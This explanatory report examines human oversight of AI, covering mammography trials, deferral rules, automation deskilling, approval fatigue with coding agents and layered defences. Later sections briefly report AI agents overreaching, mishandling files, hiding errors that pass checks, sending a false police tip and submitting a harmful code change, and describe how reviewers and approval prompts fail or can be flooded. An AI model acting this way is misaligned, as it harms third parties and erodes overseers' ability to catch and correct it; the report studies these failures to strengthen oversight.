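*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a screening process in which an AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, which were 7% of the total. For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marked suspicious spots on the image. Radiologists could see the score from the start but were told to display the marks only at the end of their reading. They decided in every case whether to recall the woman for more tests.

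| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

In one trial, radiologists with AI support found 29% more cancers per woman screened, with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never cause harm, so finding more is not automatically a benefit. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which are found between one screening and the next. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* that there were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. This shows that AI support was not appreciably worse, but the difference could be due to chance.

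The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers in the AI-supported group and 93 in the other group. Screening therefore found 76 more cancers in the AI-supported group, but that group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers would probably otherwise have been found later, for example at the next screening, or perhaps never. Many were small invasive tumours, which are worth finding early, and there was no increase in the least aggressive form of early cancer. Longer follow-up would show how much the women benefited.

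Strictly, the trial shows augmentation, because the AI did not decide alone in any group. Radiologists filtered its output, recalling only 39% of the women it rated as extra high risk, although they were told to recall all but obvious false alarms. Recalling everybody with a score of 10 would have meant 3,800 recalls instead of 1,110. Norwegian data give a rough idea of how an AI might do alone. In *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, an AI set to raise as few false alarms as the first radiologist found 68.3% of cancers, while the radiologist found 68.6%. If the Swedish AI was about as good as one radiologist, the combination probably beat both, but only a third group, in which the AI decided alone, could have settled it.

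### Why the trial may have gone better

The trial compared AI support with two radiologists who had no AI, while the X-ray experiment compared the same radiologists with and without it. If anything, this difference made it easier for AI support to show a benefit in the X-ray experiment, since two radiologists are harder to outperform than one.

A more likely reason is that part of the AI's contribution in Sweden was to direct a second radiologist to the 7% of examinations where its score indicated cancer was most likely. This did not depend on how well anybody weighed the AI's evidence.

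The marks also showed radiologists where on the image to look again, so they could decide whether anything was there. The chest X-ray AI gave only a probability for each condition. A radiologist who disagreed with "40%" could not tell what the AI had detected, or whether it was a shadow they had already considered.

Holding back the marks encouraged radiologists to search for themselves first, but they could see the score throughout, so the design only partly had them judge before seeing the AI's answer. Hernström and colleagues intended the visible score to create a "beneficial bias". Radiologists should raise fewer false alarms when they know that cancer is unlikely, and miss fewer cancers when they know that it is likely. Because the score comes from the image that the radiologist is about to read, showing it could in theory lead to the same double counting as in the X-ray experiment,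 but false alarms hardly rose.

The sixteen Swedish radiologists also worked with the AI as part of their normal jobs and learned which of the recalled women had cancer. Detection was 20% higher with AI support among the first 80,000 women and 29% higher in the whole trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have been learning how to use the AI, though chance could also explain a change of that size.

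The trial introduced all these features together, so it can't show which mattered. Comparisons with other screening studies offer a hint. Hernström and colleagues cite a Swedish and a Hungarian study in which AI raised detection by only 4–5%. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that in the Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, radiologists did not see the AI's results while reading, and the AI was a separate reader that could send a case to a consensus meeting. But these studies used different software, and two non-randomised studies cited in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* found increases of 17% and 18%.

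### Deferral

If people combine AI advice with their own judgement badly, an alternative is not to ask them to. Deferral is a rule that sends some cases to the AI alone and others to a person. For each case, it picks whichever option has the lowest expected cost:

expected cost = (cost of an error × chance of an error) + cost of human time

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 X-rays, 800 clear and 200 unclear. The AI is right on 95% of the clear ones and 70% of the unclear ones. The radiologist is right on 85% of each.

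| Who decides | Clear (800) | Unclear (200) | Right in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 760 | 140 | 900 |
| Radiologist alone | 680 | 170 | 850 |
| AI on clear, radiologist on unclear | 760 | 170 | 930 |

Dividing the cases between the AI and the radiologist gives 930 right answers, more than either achieves alone, although they never work on the same X-ray. At $10 per reading, the radiologist's 200 readings cost $2,000 and prevent 30 errors, or about $67 per error prevented. Deferral is worthwhile if an average error costs more than that. Having the radiologist read the clear X-rays as well would cost another $8,000 and add 80 errors.

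It is still possible to get more than 930 of the 1,000 X-rays right. If the AI and the radiologist err independently, at least one of them is right on about 985. Getting all of those right would require knowing, for every X-ray, which of the two to believe.

Agarwal and colleagues used their data to calculate the best rule for choosing who should check each case for airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lung): the AI, a radiologist, or a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. If a missed diagnosis costs less than about $100, the AI should decide almost every case. As that cost rises, the share of cases that go to a radiologist grows to 51%, and in most of these the radiologist should not see the AI's prediction. The most accurate rule leads to better decisions than sending every case to an unaided radiologist, and it saves about half the radiologists' time.

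If radiologists combined evidence correctly, they should see the AI's prediction in every case they handle, and it would be worth involving them in many more cases. The advice to keep people and AI apart therefore depends on radiologists making errors that better training or a better display might reduce. The Swedish marks may be such a display.

### What breaks deferral

The hospital doesn't know in advance which X-rays are unclear, so the rule has to rely on the AI's own confidence. Suppose it sends the 200 X-rays with the lowest confidence to the radiologist. Sending an unclear X-ray adds 0.15 right answers on average, and sending a clear one loses 0.10. The rule therefore beats the AI alone only if more than 80 of the 200 are unclear. If the confidence scores picked out unclear X-rays no better than chance, about 40 would be unclear, and the total would fall to 890 right answers.

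When the AI decides high-confidence cases alone, no person reviews the errors it makes in them. In the Norwegian data, 26 of 1,254 cancers had the AI's lowest score. Letting the AI clear every examination with that score would miss all 26. But radiologists had found only 3 of them at screening, and the other 23 were interval cancers. The harm done by a confident AI error depends on whether a person would have caught it, and the same cases are often hard for both the AI and people.

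Conditions can also change after somebody sets the rule. Suppose a new scanner lowers the AI's accuracy on clear X-rays from 95% to 80%. The divided system then gets 810 right, fewer than the radiologist would alone. The radiologist sees only the unclear X-rays, so nobody may notice the drop. An update to the AI can also change what a score means. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a newer version of the software used in the Swedish trial gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the older version. For interval cancers, the share with the top score stayed at about 45%. The newer version is an improvement, but a hospital that kept its old threshold would be using a different rule without having chosen to.

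The radiologist may also be less accurate on the cases the rule leaves them. A radiologist who is right on 85% of all X-rays could be right on about 89% of clear ones and only 70% of unclear ones. Deferral would then produce 900 right answers, no more than the AI alone, and the hospital would have paid for 200 readings. The hospital can't see this from overall accuracy, so it has to test the radiologist separately on unclear cases.

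Even that test may mislead, because people can behave differently when every case is hard. The radiologists in the X-ray experiment read unclear images mixed with ordinary ones. Agarwal and colleagues caution that a real deferral system could change what people expect of the cases they receive. A radiologist who knows that the AI has already taken the easy cases may diagnose disease too often. Reading only hard cases may also affect attention and skill.

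### When the AI is better on every type of case

Now suppose a new AI is right on 95% of clear and unclear X-rays alike, while the radiologist is still right on 85%. The deferral rule would send every X-ray to the AI. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled in 2024, when the AI was better than the person, the AI alone also did better on average than the two together. But people could still make the decisions more accurate in some ways.

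Berger and colleagues studied a procedure in which it takes two people to overrule the AI. The odds that the AI's answer is right start at 19 to 1. If one radiologist disagrees, the odds fall to about 3.4 to 1, so the hospital should still follow the AI. If a second radiologist disagrees without knowing the first one's view, the odds fall to about 0.6 to 1, and the two radiologists are more likely to be right. In 1,000 cases, radiologists following this rule would correct about 36 errors and introduce about 21, raising the number of correct answers from 950 to about 965.

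This rule achieves complementarity even though the radiologists are worse than the AI on every type of case, but it is expensive. One radiologist has to read all 1,000 X-rays, and a second has to read the 185 or so on which the first disagrees with the AI. At $10 a reading, each error avoided costs about $800. The gain also depends on the assumption that two radiologists are both wrong on only 2.25% of cases. If they were both wrong on 5%, because they tend to misread the same images, the rule would produce about 10 more errors than the AI alone.

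People can also contribute information that the AI lacks. A radiologist who is right 85% of the time may be almost certain in a particular case, for example because the patient had the same harmless scar ten years ago. A rule based on the AI's confidence can't identify such cases, since the AI has no information about the scar. The radiologist needs a way to take over the case, or to enter the fact so that the AI can use it.

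When a person knows something the AI does not, entering that fact into the system may be better than taking over the decision. In the X-ray experiment, the combination that beat the AI was a formula that used the radiologists' assessments as one of its inputs. The formula weighed the evidence, which the radiologists did badly. Agarwal and colleagues note that people might report differently if they knew that a formula would make the decision, such as by exaggerating to get their way. The advantage would also shrink as AI systems gain access to patients' records.

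Finally, people have to check whether the AI is still better, which is hard for a radiologist who is less accurate than the AI. Suppose the hospital has a radiologist re-read 40 X-rays a week. While the AI is right 95% of the time, the two will disagree on about 7 of the 40, mostly because the radiologist is wrong. If the AI's accuracy drops to 80%, they will disagree on about 12, an increase the hospital could easily mistake for a bad week. Biopsy results, or a panel of specialists like the one in the X-ray experiment, would reveal the drop much sooner than one radiologist's second opinion.

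## Attention, time and skill under long use

Companies usually test human review when the AI system is new. The reviewers have recently done the job by hand, expect mistakes and look for them. After a year of mostly correct outputs, the same people may look less closely, have more cases to review and be out of practice, even if the software hasn't changed.

### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge set out the problem in a short paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued roughly as follows:

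1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify. They leave the operator with the rest, including taking over when the automation fails.
2. An operator usually takes over because something has already gone wrong, so the job then needs more skill than usual.
3. It needs practised skill and up-to-date knowledge of what the plant is doing. Skill fades without use, and people build up a picture of the plant by controlling it.
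4. Automation removes both the practice and the control.
5. The operator is therefore least prepared when the plant most needs them.

An experienced operator can bring a process smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. Bainbridge feared that years of monitoring would turn an expert back into a beginner. An operator who is out of practice also can't easily tell whether a gauge is swinging because of a fault in the plant or their own clumsy handling.

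The damage may take a generation to appear. Bainbridge noted that former manual operators monitored the automated plants of her time with skills their successors would never have a chance to learn. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anybody to step in, may need the largest investment in training.

Automation can make a plant safer overall even if her argument is right. Suppose a control room has 100 disturbances a year and operators working by hand resolve 95 of them, leaving 5 failures. With automation, the system resolves 98 and leaves the 2 hardest to operators who are out of practice and resolve only half. The plant then has 1 failure a year instead of 5. But a company that assumed its operators would resolve 95% of the remaining disturbances would expect 0.1 failures a year, a tenth of the actual number.

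### The time budget

A thorough review of one switching plan might take six minutes, so reviewing 1,000 recommendations a week would take 100 hours. One operator working 40 hours has 2.4 minutes for each, even with no breaks, telephone calls or other duties. The shortage may not appear in a trial with 200 recommendations a week, because the same operator would have 12 minutes for each, twice the time needed.

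The company could hire two more operators, or it could have one operator review 400 recommendations properly. A random 400 would contain about 20 of the 50 errors, and an operator who catches 80% would stop 16. In the earlier threshold example, the operator stopped 36 errors by reviewing the 400 recommendations that the tool had picked as most doubtful. To match that by reviewing every recommendation, the operator would have to catch 72% of all errors with only 2.4 minutes per recommendation.

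### Watching for something that rarely happens

Attention also declines when there is enough time. In the best-known of Norman Mackworth's experiments, published in 1950, people watched a pointer move around a dial and reported its occasional double jumps. They missed about 16% in the first half hour and about 26% in the second, after which the rate hardly rose. Bainbridge cites Mackworth's experiments as evidence that it is "impossible" for anyone to watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. That is too strong, but a rise of ten percentage points in missed jumps within an hour is still serious.

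Something similar may happen to doctors over a working day. Huang, Michal and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection*, analysed 1,700 colonoscopies at a Montreal hospital. In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera, partly to find growths called adenomas that can become cancer. When an AI marked suspicious spots, doctors found adenomas in 49.9% of their first three patients of the day but only 39.9% of later ones. Without AI, the figure stayed at about 40% all day. General tiredness should have lowered detection with or without AI, so doctors may have stopped responding to the alerts. This is a conference abstract, and patients were not randomly assigned to early or late appointments.

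People also miss more targets when targets are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to find tools in cluttered images that resembled luggage scans. People missed 7% of the tools when 50% of the images contained one, 16% when 10% did and 30% when 1% did. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) reports the same pattern among radiologists. They missed 12% of cancers in a test set where half the mammograms showed cancer, but 30% when the researchers mixed the same mammograms into ordinary screening work, where cancer is rare.

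If the control-room operator missed wrong plans at the rates from the luggage experiment, the catch rate would fall as the tool improved:

| AI error rate | Wrong plans in 1,000 | Catch rate | Wrong plans missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 93% | 35 |
| 10% | 100 | 84% | 16 |
| 1% | 10 | 70% | 3 |

Fewer errors get through with the better tool, but the operator catches a smaller share of the errors it makes. Cutting the tool's error rate from 10% to 1% reduces the number of wrong plans by 90% and the number the operator misses by 81%.

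Some of this decline can be sensible, since a good reviewer demands stronger evidence before objecting when errors are rare. If a missed error does ten times as much harm as a needless override, the best cutoff for the earlier operator with a sensitivity of 2.0 catches 75% of errors when 5% of plans are wrong, but only 44% when 1% are. If a missed error does 100 times as much harm, the best cutoff still catches 84% at the 1% error rate. The danger is that people adjust to how rare errors are without accounting for how much harm one would do.

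### Taking over at short notice

Situation awareness is noticing what is happening around you and understanding what it means. A person who controls a process maintains this awareness as part of the work. Bainbridge reports that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who takes over from a failed computer may have to act long before they understand what the process is doing.

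Automation can also hide a developing problem. Bainbridge points out that when a controller keeps compensating for a fault, the readings don't drift, so nobody sees a trend until the controller can no longer compensate. In the control room, the tool might relieve the same line six times in one afternoon. Each plan looks reasonable, and the operator approves it. When the tool runs out of options, the operator has to take over with the switches in an unusual arrangement and a line that has been in difficulty for hours.

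Air France Flight 447 is the best-known accident of this kind. On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure its airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. The captain was on a rest break, so two co-pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude, at night, with unreliable speed readings. One of them pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, slowed and stalled: its wings no longer produced enough lift. It hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

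The French accident investigator, the BEA, published its final report in 2012. The speed readings had recovered within about a minute, but the crew never recognised the stall, although a warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The warning then became misleading because the computers rejected the data it relied on when the measured speed was very low. It stopped while the stall was at its worst and started again when the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do. The BEA found that neither co-pilot had practised manual flying or the procedure for unreliable airspeed at high altitude.

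The accident closely fits Bainbridge's argument, since the crew lacked practice and didn't understand what was happening. But a single accident can't show how often crews fail this way. Other crews had lost their speed readings in similar conditions and kept control. Better probes or a clearer warning might also have saved the aircraft without any change in the pilots' skill.

### Endoscopists with the AI switched off

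Colonoscopy has provided the most direct test of whether professionals lose skill after using AI. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks possible growths, as part of a trial in which it ran on some days and not on others. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those in the three months after. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

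Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, did not change.

With the AI switched on, the same centres found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the original 28.4%. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI, because using it had already made the doctors in the comparison group worse. But the rate could also have fallen in both groups because the patients and working conditions had changed, which they probably had. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Endoscopists may have been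 busier, and their patients may have had fewer adenomas. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they didn't know why more than a third of the patients had come.

Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, said there were several reasons to be cautious about blaming AI alone, in a comment for Science Media Centre UK that also appears in Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accepted the decline but called it "skill reallocation" in a letter to the journal, published under the original study's title. Doctors with a reliable detector may spend less effort scanning each image and more on exposing the whole bowel wall or judging what they find. This shift is harmful only if nobody preserves the skills that doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. In their published reply, the Polish researchers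 called their work hypothesis-generating and asked for proper trials.

A Norwegian trial followed in June 2026. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted the patients in whom the endoscopist found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

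| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group was significantly worse after the AI was removed. The inexperienced endoscopists improved significantly while using it, but the apparent gain that remained afterwards almost disappeared when the researchers adjusted for which endoscopist performed each examination. With the same adjustment, the experienced endoscopists' odds of finding a polyp after the AI was removed were 0.93 times their original odds (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). A modest loss is therefore still possible, though one as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69 looks unlikely.

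This was not a direct replication, since it used different software and a different measure of success. It also tested doctors after they had stopped using AI altogether, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear after the AI is removed.

Japanese data make that explanation less convincing. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, studied a centre with AI in half of its examination rooms, so AI was in continuing use there too. Over three years and 4,712 matched colonoscopies, detection without AI did not decline. However, doctors may have improved with experience over that time, which could have hidden a loss of skill. Together, the studies do not establish that AI makes endoscopists worse, and the Polish result could easily have come from changes in patients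 and workload.

### Approving what an AI agent does

An agent that asks before each risky step can produce dozens or hundreds of requests a day. Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop examining requests because there are so many. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its permission prompts. Careful review could produce the same rate if about 97% of the requests are harmless. The same users reject 39% of the agent's proposed plans, which suggests they engage with larger decisions, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

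A test with planted errors is more informative. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work with the agent, and at one point replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after more than 50 prompts.

The decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but fatigue explains little of the overall failure, because even fresh testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where they had nothing of their own to lose. Those who had answered 50 prompts may have been clicking faster from the start. Anthropic published the figures to support replacing most of these prompts with an automated check.

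Approval prompts can weaken user review when they are too frequent or leave out important information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt didn't include enough information. For example, users might have to approve a script without seeing that it deletes files.

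Other errors produce no warning. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent whose code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed visibly, and sometimes contained an error that passed the available checks. People noticed the visible failures but often missed the hidden errors while feeling highly confident, because they ran generic checks that could not reveal the fault or misread evidence that did. Measuring how busy or attentive a reviewer appears would therefore not be enough to tell whether the review works.

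A better display may not solve this. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) first watched 12 people use a web-browsing agent. When the task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, ten of twelve attempts ended with a wrong answer. The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Another 12 people found errors faster with it, but their accuracy hardly changed, and they were more confident in the agent when they missed an error. With so few participants, the study could have missed a moderate gain in accuracy.

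### "Oversight degrades the overseer"

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) extend Bainbridge's argument to agents, arguing that "oversight degrades the overseer". Overseeing an agent requires sustained attention, critical judgement and knowledge of the task. People who hand the work to an agent practise that judgement less and spend their time approving steps that are usually fine, so their ability to oversee declines.

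Developers often train and evaluate AI systems using people's reactions, which adds a feedback loop that the automated plants Bainbridge described did not have. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, and developers count approval as success, training will favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. These make careful review even harder, so the next round of approvals is less reliable.

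The experiments with agents show that people often oversee them badly, but these experiments lasted hours at most, so they can't show that anybody's ability declined over months. Much of the evidence for lost skill comes from people who used AI to do a task, such as writing an essay, not from people whose job was to check the AI. A reviewer who investigates each doubtful case might even get better at the work. The feedback loop is a plausible prediction, but Mitchell and her co-authors do not report observing it.

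Mitchell and colleagues also answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page to read, while an agent takes actions that somebody has to authorise as they happen, and that agents are changing too fast for people to adjust. The second is that better explanations and logs will be enough. They agree that these would help, but say people need attention and skill to use them. The third is that better-aligned systems might need no oversight. They reply that safety rules require it now, and that training on human preferences can't replace oversight if the people giving those preferences judge badly.

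### What might keep a check working

*Rotation and breaks.* Mitchell and colleagues propose limiting sessions and moving people between tasks. Mackworth tested a simple version in the laboratory and found that alternating half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest prevented the decline. The Montreal results suggest trying something similar in hospitals, but the researchers did not test a different schedule. Rotation also has a drawback in a control room, because the person taking over needs time to learn the state of the grid.

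*Planted test cases.* A company can insert known errors to test whether reviewers catch them. Suppose the improved tool makes only 10 errors a week and the company adds 40 faulty plans, which its software will block even if the operator approves them. The share of faulty plans the operator sees rises from 1% to about 5%. At six minutes each, the extra reviews take four hours a week. If the operator catches 24 of the 40, the company can estimate a catch rate of 60%, give or take 15 percentage points, provided the planted errors resemble real ones. Its ordinary records can't provide this figure because they omit errors nobody noticed.

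Anthropic's experiment used planted commands to measure the catch rate, not to improve it. In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues found that short bursts of searching with many targets and full feedback reduced the number of rare targets that people missed afterwards. Bainbridge warned that artificially raising the number of computer failures would make operators distrust the computer. Separate practice sessions, or telling operators afterwards which plans were planted, might avoid that distrust. Mitchell and colleagues add that managers could misuse the results to monitor staff.

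*Practice without AI.* Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in each shift, or practice on a simulator where that is unsafe. A simulator can't reproduce unforeseen faults, so she recommended teaching general problem-solving strategies rather than fixed responses. Van de Sande and colleagues propose regular work with the AI switched off and separate records of performance with and without it. None of the colonoscopy studies compared doctors with and without such practice. The Polish endoscopists already performed almost half of their examinations without AI, so if their loss of skill was real, alternating was not enough to prevent it. Deliberate practice with feedback might work better.

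*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that sending every action to a tiring reviewer can be less safe than sending fewer, because routine requests use up the attention that a dangerous one needs. In a consultation response described in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft similarly argues that agents should refer only high-impact or uncertain actions to people. The *Consensus* also describes Google DeepMind's warning that attackers could deliberately flood reviewers with requests. Many users would also welcome fewer interruptions. In a survey of 21 experienced users of coding agents, reported in *Hedwig* (2026), 11 preferred to check in at key milestones.

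In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or blocked each action as it came up. Another group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four types of action, such as spending money or deleting something. The rules cut the number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but the group using them blocked only about 40% of the unwanted actions, 20 percentage points less than the group that decided case by case.

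The rules themselves rarely let an unwanted action through. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead, people had approved 133 when asked. The experiment therefore reduced the number of approvals without making each one more careful. Yan compared whole designs, so the results can't establish why people with standing rules approved more, or whether people would do better if each remaining request showed what the action would change and whether the user had asked for it.

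## Where failures are caught

When reviewers approve most of what they see, the outcome depends on what else can stop an error. If a control-room operator approves a wrong switching plan, the town may still keep its power. Testing may already have exposed the fault, software may block the plan, or a relay may disconnect the overloaded line before it is damaged. Each of these is a layer of defence, a point at which somebody or something can stop or undo a failure.

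### Six layers and what each can see

| Layer | What it can see | When it acts | Can the harm still be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | Failures in situations the testers thought of | Weeks or months before | Nothing has happened yet |
| Automatic limits | Whether an output breaks a fixed rule | In milliseconds, before the output takes effect | Nothing has happened yet |
| Reviewer | What the screens show, plus their own knowledge | In seconds to hours | Nothing has happened yet if they must approve; some harm may be done if they can only step in |
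| The system's own safeguards | The state of the equipment or file, whatever the AI recommended | In milliseconds for a relay, days for an office | Partly: they usually limit the harm |
| People affected | What the decision did to them, but often not why | In days to years | Money can be repaid, but an injury often can't be reversed |
| Later audit | Patterns across many cases | In months or years | Mostly only for future cases |

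Testing and automatic limits are the easiest places to stop an error, but both depend on what people anticipated. Testers who never simulate a stuck sensor won't learn how the tool responds to one. A limit that blocks any plan that would load a power line above its rated current works regardless of why the tool made the mistake, but it depends on an accurate measurement of the line's current.

A protective relay measures the current directly, so it can act even if the tool, the limit and the operator were all wrong. This protects the line, but some customers may lose power, and the load moves to neighbouring lines. An office can have a similar safeguard, such as a rule that it may not take money from anyone's wages until that person has replied.

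People affected by a decision often know facts that nobody else does, but they can only complain about a decision they know of. The people whom Michigan's MIDAS system suspected of fraud often hadn't seen its questionnaires, and a patient whose sepsis never triggered an alert is unlikely to know that it should have. Auditors who later reviewed MIDAS could see a pattern that no single claimant could, but by then the state had begun taking people's money.

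Two incidents from 2026 show how much can depend on whoever receives an AI's output. Fortune (2026) reports in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, which presumably kept detectives from acting on it, but the incident took two months to be detected and reported. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) describes a Claude model submitting a harmful change to a real software project, whose human maintainer stopped it.

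The people who receive an AI's output are a poor safeguard against its failures, because they haven't agreed to check it. The Philadelphia police didn't know that an AI was sending them tips. If the tip had looked more plausible, a detective might have spent days on it before anyone at Anthropic noticed.

### Failures that no reviewer could catch

Chiodo and colleagues sort the failures of human-in-the-loop systems into five groups: faults in the AI, the process around it, the interface, the person, and outside circumstances such as unreasonable laws. Only one of these groups concerns the person doing the checking, though people often blame such failures on "human error".

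Their analysis finds faults from every group in a fatal 2018 crash involving one of Uber's self-driving test cars. The car detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, but its developers had not programmed it to recognise people crossing the road away from a crossing point. It spent the next 4.1 seconds classifying the person variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and "other". It predicted a collision 1.5 seconds before impact and warned the driver 0.2 seconds before, roughly a human reaction time. The driver took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian.

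No driver could have used that warning, so the driver could not have succeeded as a backup under this process. A driver watching the road might still have braked in time, but this one had been looking down for the last 6 seconds and so failed as a lookout. Uber needed a lookout, but it had designed a job in which the driver had nothing to do for the 19 minutes before the crash.

Chiodo and colleagues use the 2019 Notre-Dame fire, which involved no AI, to show how a human check can delay a correct alarm. The system detected the fire and sent the word "fire" to an employee on his third day, without the exact location. French fire alarms don't call the fire brigade automatically, to avoid false callouts, so a guard first had to confirm the fire. He climbed to the attic of the wrong building. Nobody called the brigade until more than 30 minutes after the first detection. The check had no time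 limit after which the alarm would go to the brigade without confirmation.

The layers in the control room would cope very differently with different faults:

| Failure | Testing | Automatic limits | Operator | Relays and other safeguards | People affected | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty sensor | Only if testers simulate the fault | Yes, if they compare two sensors | Only with another reading to check | Yes, if they have their own sensor | Only after a power cut | Yes, if the logs include other readings |
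| Unfamiliar situation | Rarely | If the plan breaks a fixed limit | Often, given enough time | If equipment overloads | Sometimes, from local knowledge | Afterwards |
| Wrong objective | Not if the tests reward the same objective | Only for outcomes somebody has banned | Sometimes, if a plan looks unfair | No, because nothing is overloaded | Often | Yes, if auditors ask who bears the cost |
| Slow drift | No, because it starts later | Only once it crosses a limit | Rarely, because each plan looks normal | Late | Rarely | Yes, if it compares periods |
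| Bad interface | Yes, with realistic users and workloads | They block some resulting mistakes | Rarely, because it hides what they need | They limit some resulting damage | They see only the result | Yes, if it reconstructs the screen |

Of these failures, a wrong objective is the hardest for the technical layers to catch. Suppose the tool minimises the total power lost in a shortage, and repeatedly disconnects the same small district because it is the easiest to isolate. Every plan meets the tool's goal and keeps the lines within their limits, so the residents will probably notice the problem before the engineers do.

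Operators are also poorly placed to notice slow drift, because a small rise in errors can look like a bad week, as it could at the hospital that re-read a few X-rays. Comparing this year's results with last year's is more likely to reveal the drift.

### The Swiss cheese model

The usual picture of layered defence is psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model. Each layer is a slice of cheese, and its weaknesses are holes that can open, close and move. An accident happens when a hazard passes through a hole in every slice. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee, 2020) traces how Reason developed the model in several steps over about ten years, directly influenced by John Wreathall.

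*Swiss Cheese Model*, a page from the US healthcare quality agency AHRQ, gives the example of surgery on the wrong side of the body. One safeguard, or "slice", is a convention for labelling the sides on scans. Another is a rule that the surgeon signs the correct site when first meeting the patient, and a third is a check of the records and the mark in the operating room.

The model explains why an accident usually has several causes, and why blaming the last person involved misses most of them. It can also make a system look safer than it is, because layers can miss the same failures, just as two operators can. Five independent layers that each miss one failure in ten would let through only one in 100,000, but if 1% of failures defeat every layer, about 1,000 times as many get through.

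In the surgical example, if somebody labels the scan with the wrong side, the surgeon may mark that side and the final check may confirm that the mark matches the records. The Swiss cheese model doesn't require the layers to fail independently, and Reason stressed that the same circumstances can provoke similar errors in different people. Adding layers therefore doesn't necessarily make a system safer.

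Suppose an automatic limit blocks 20 of the 50 wrong switching plans before they reach the operator, who corrected 30 of the 50 without it. If the limit and the operator caught errors independently, the operator would still correct 60% of the remaining 30, and 12 errors would get through. But a fixed limit mostly blocks blatant errors. If the operator would have corrected all 20 anyway, they now correct only 10 of the remaining 30, and 20 errors get through, the same number as without the limit.

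The new limit may also make the operator less careful. If they now correct only 5 of the remaining 30 errors, 25 get through, which is more than before the limit was added.

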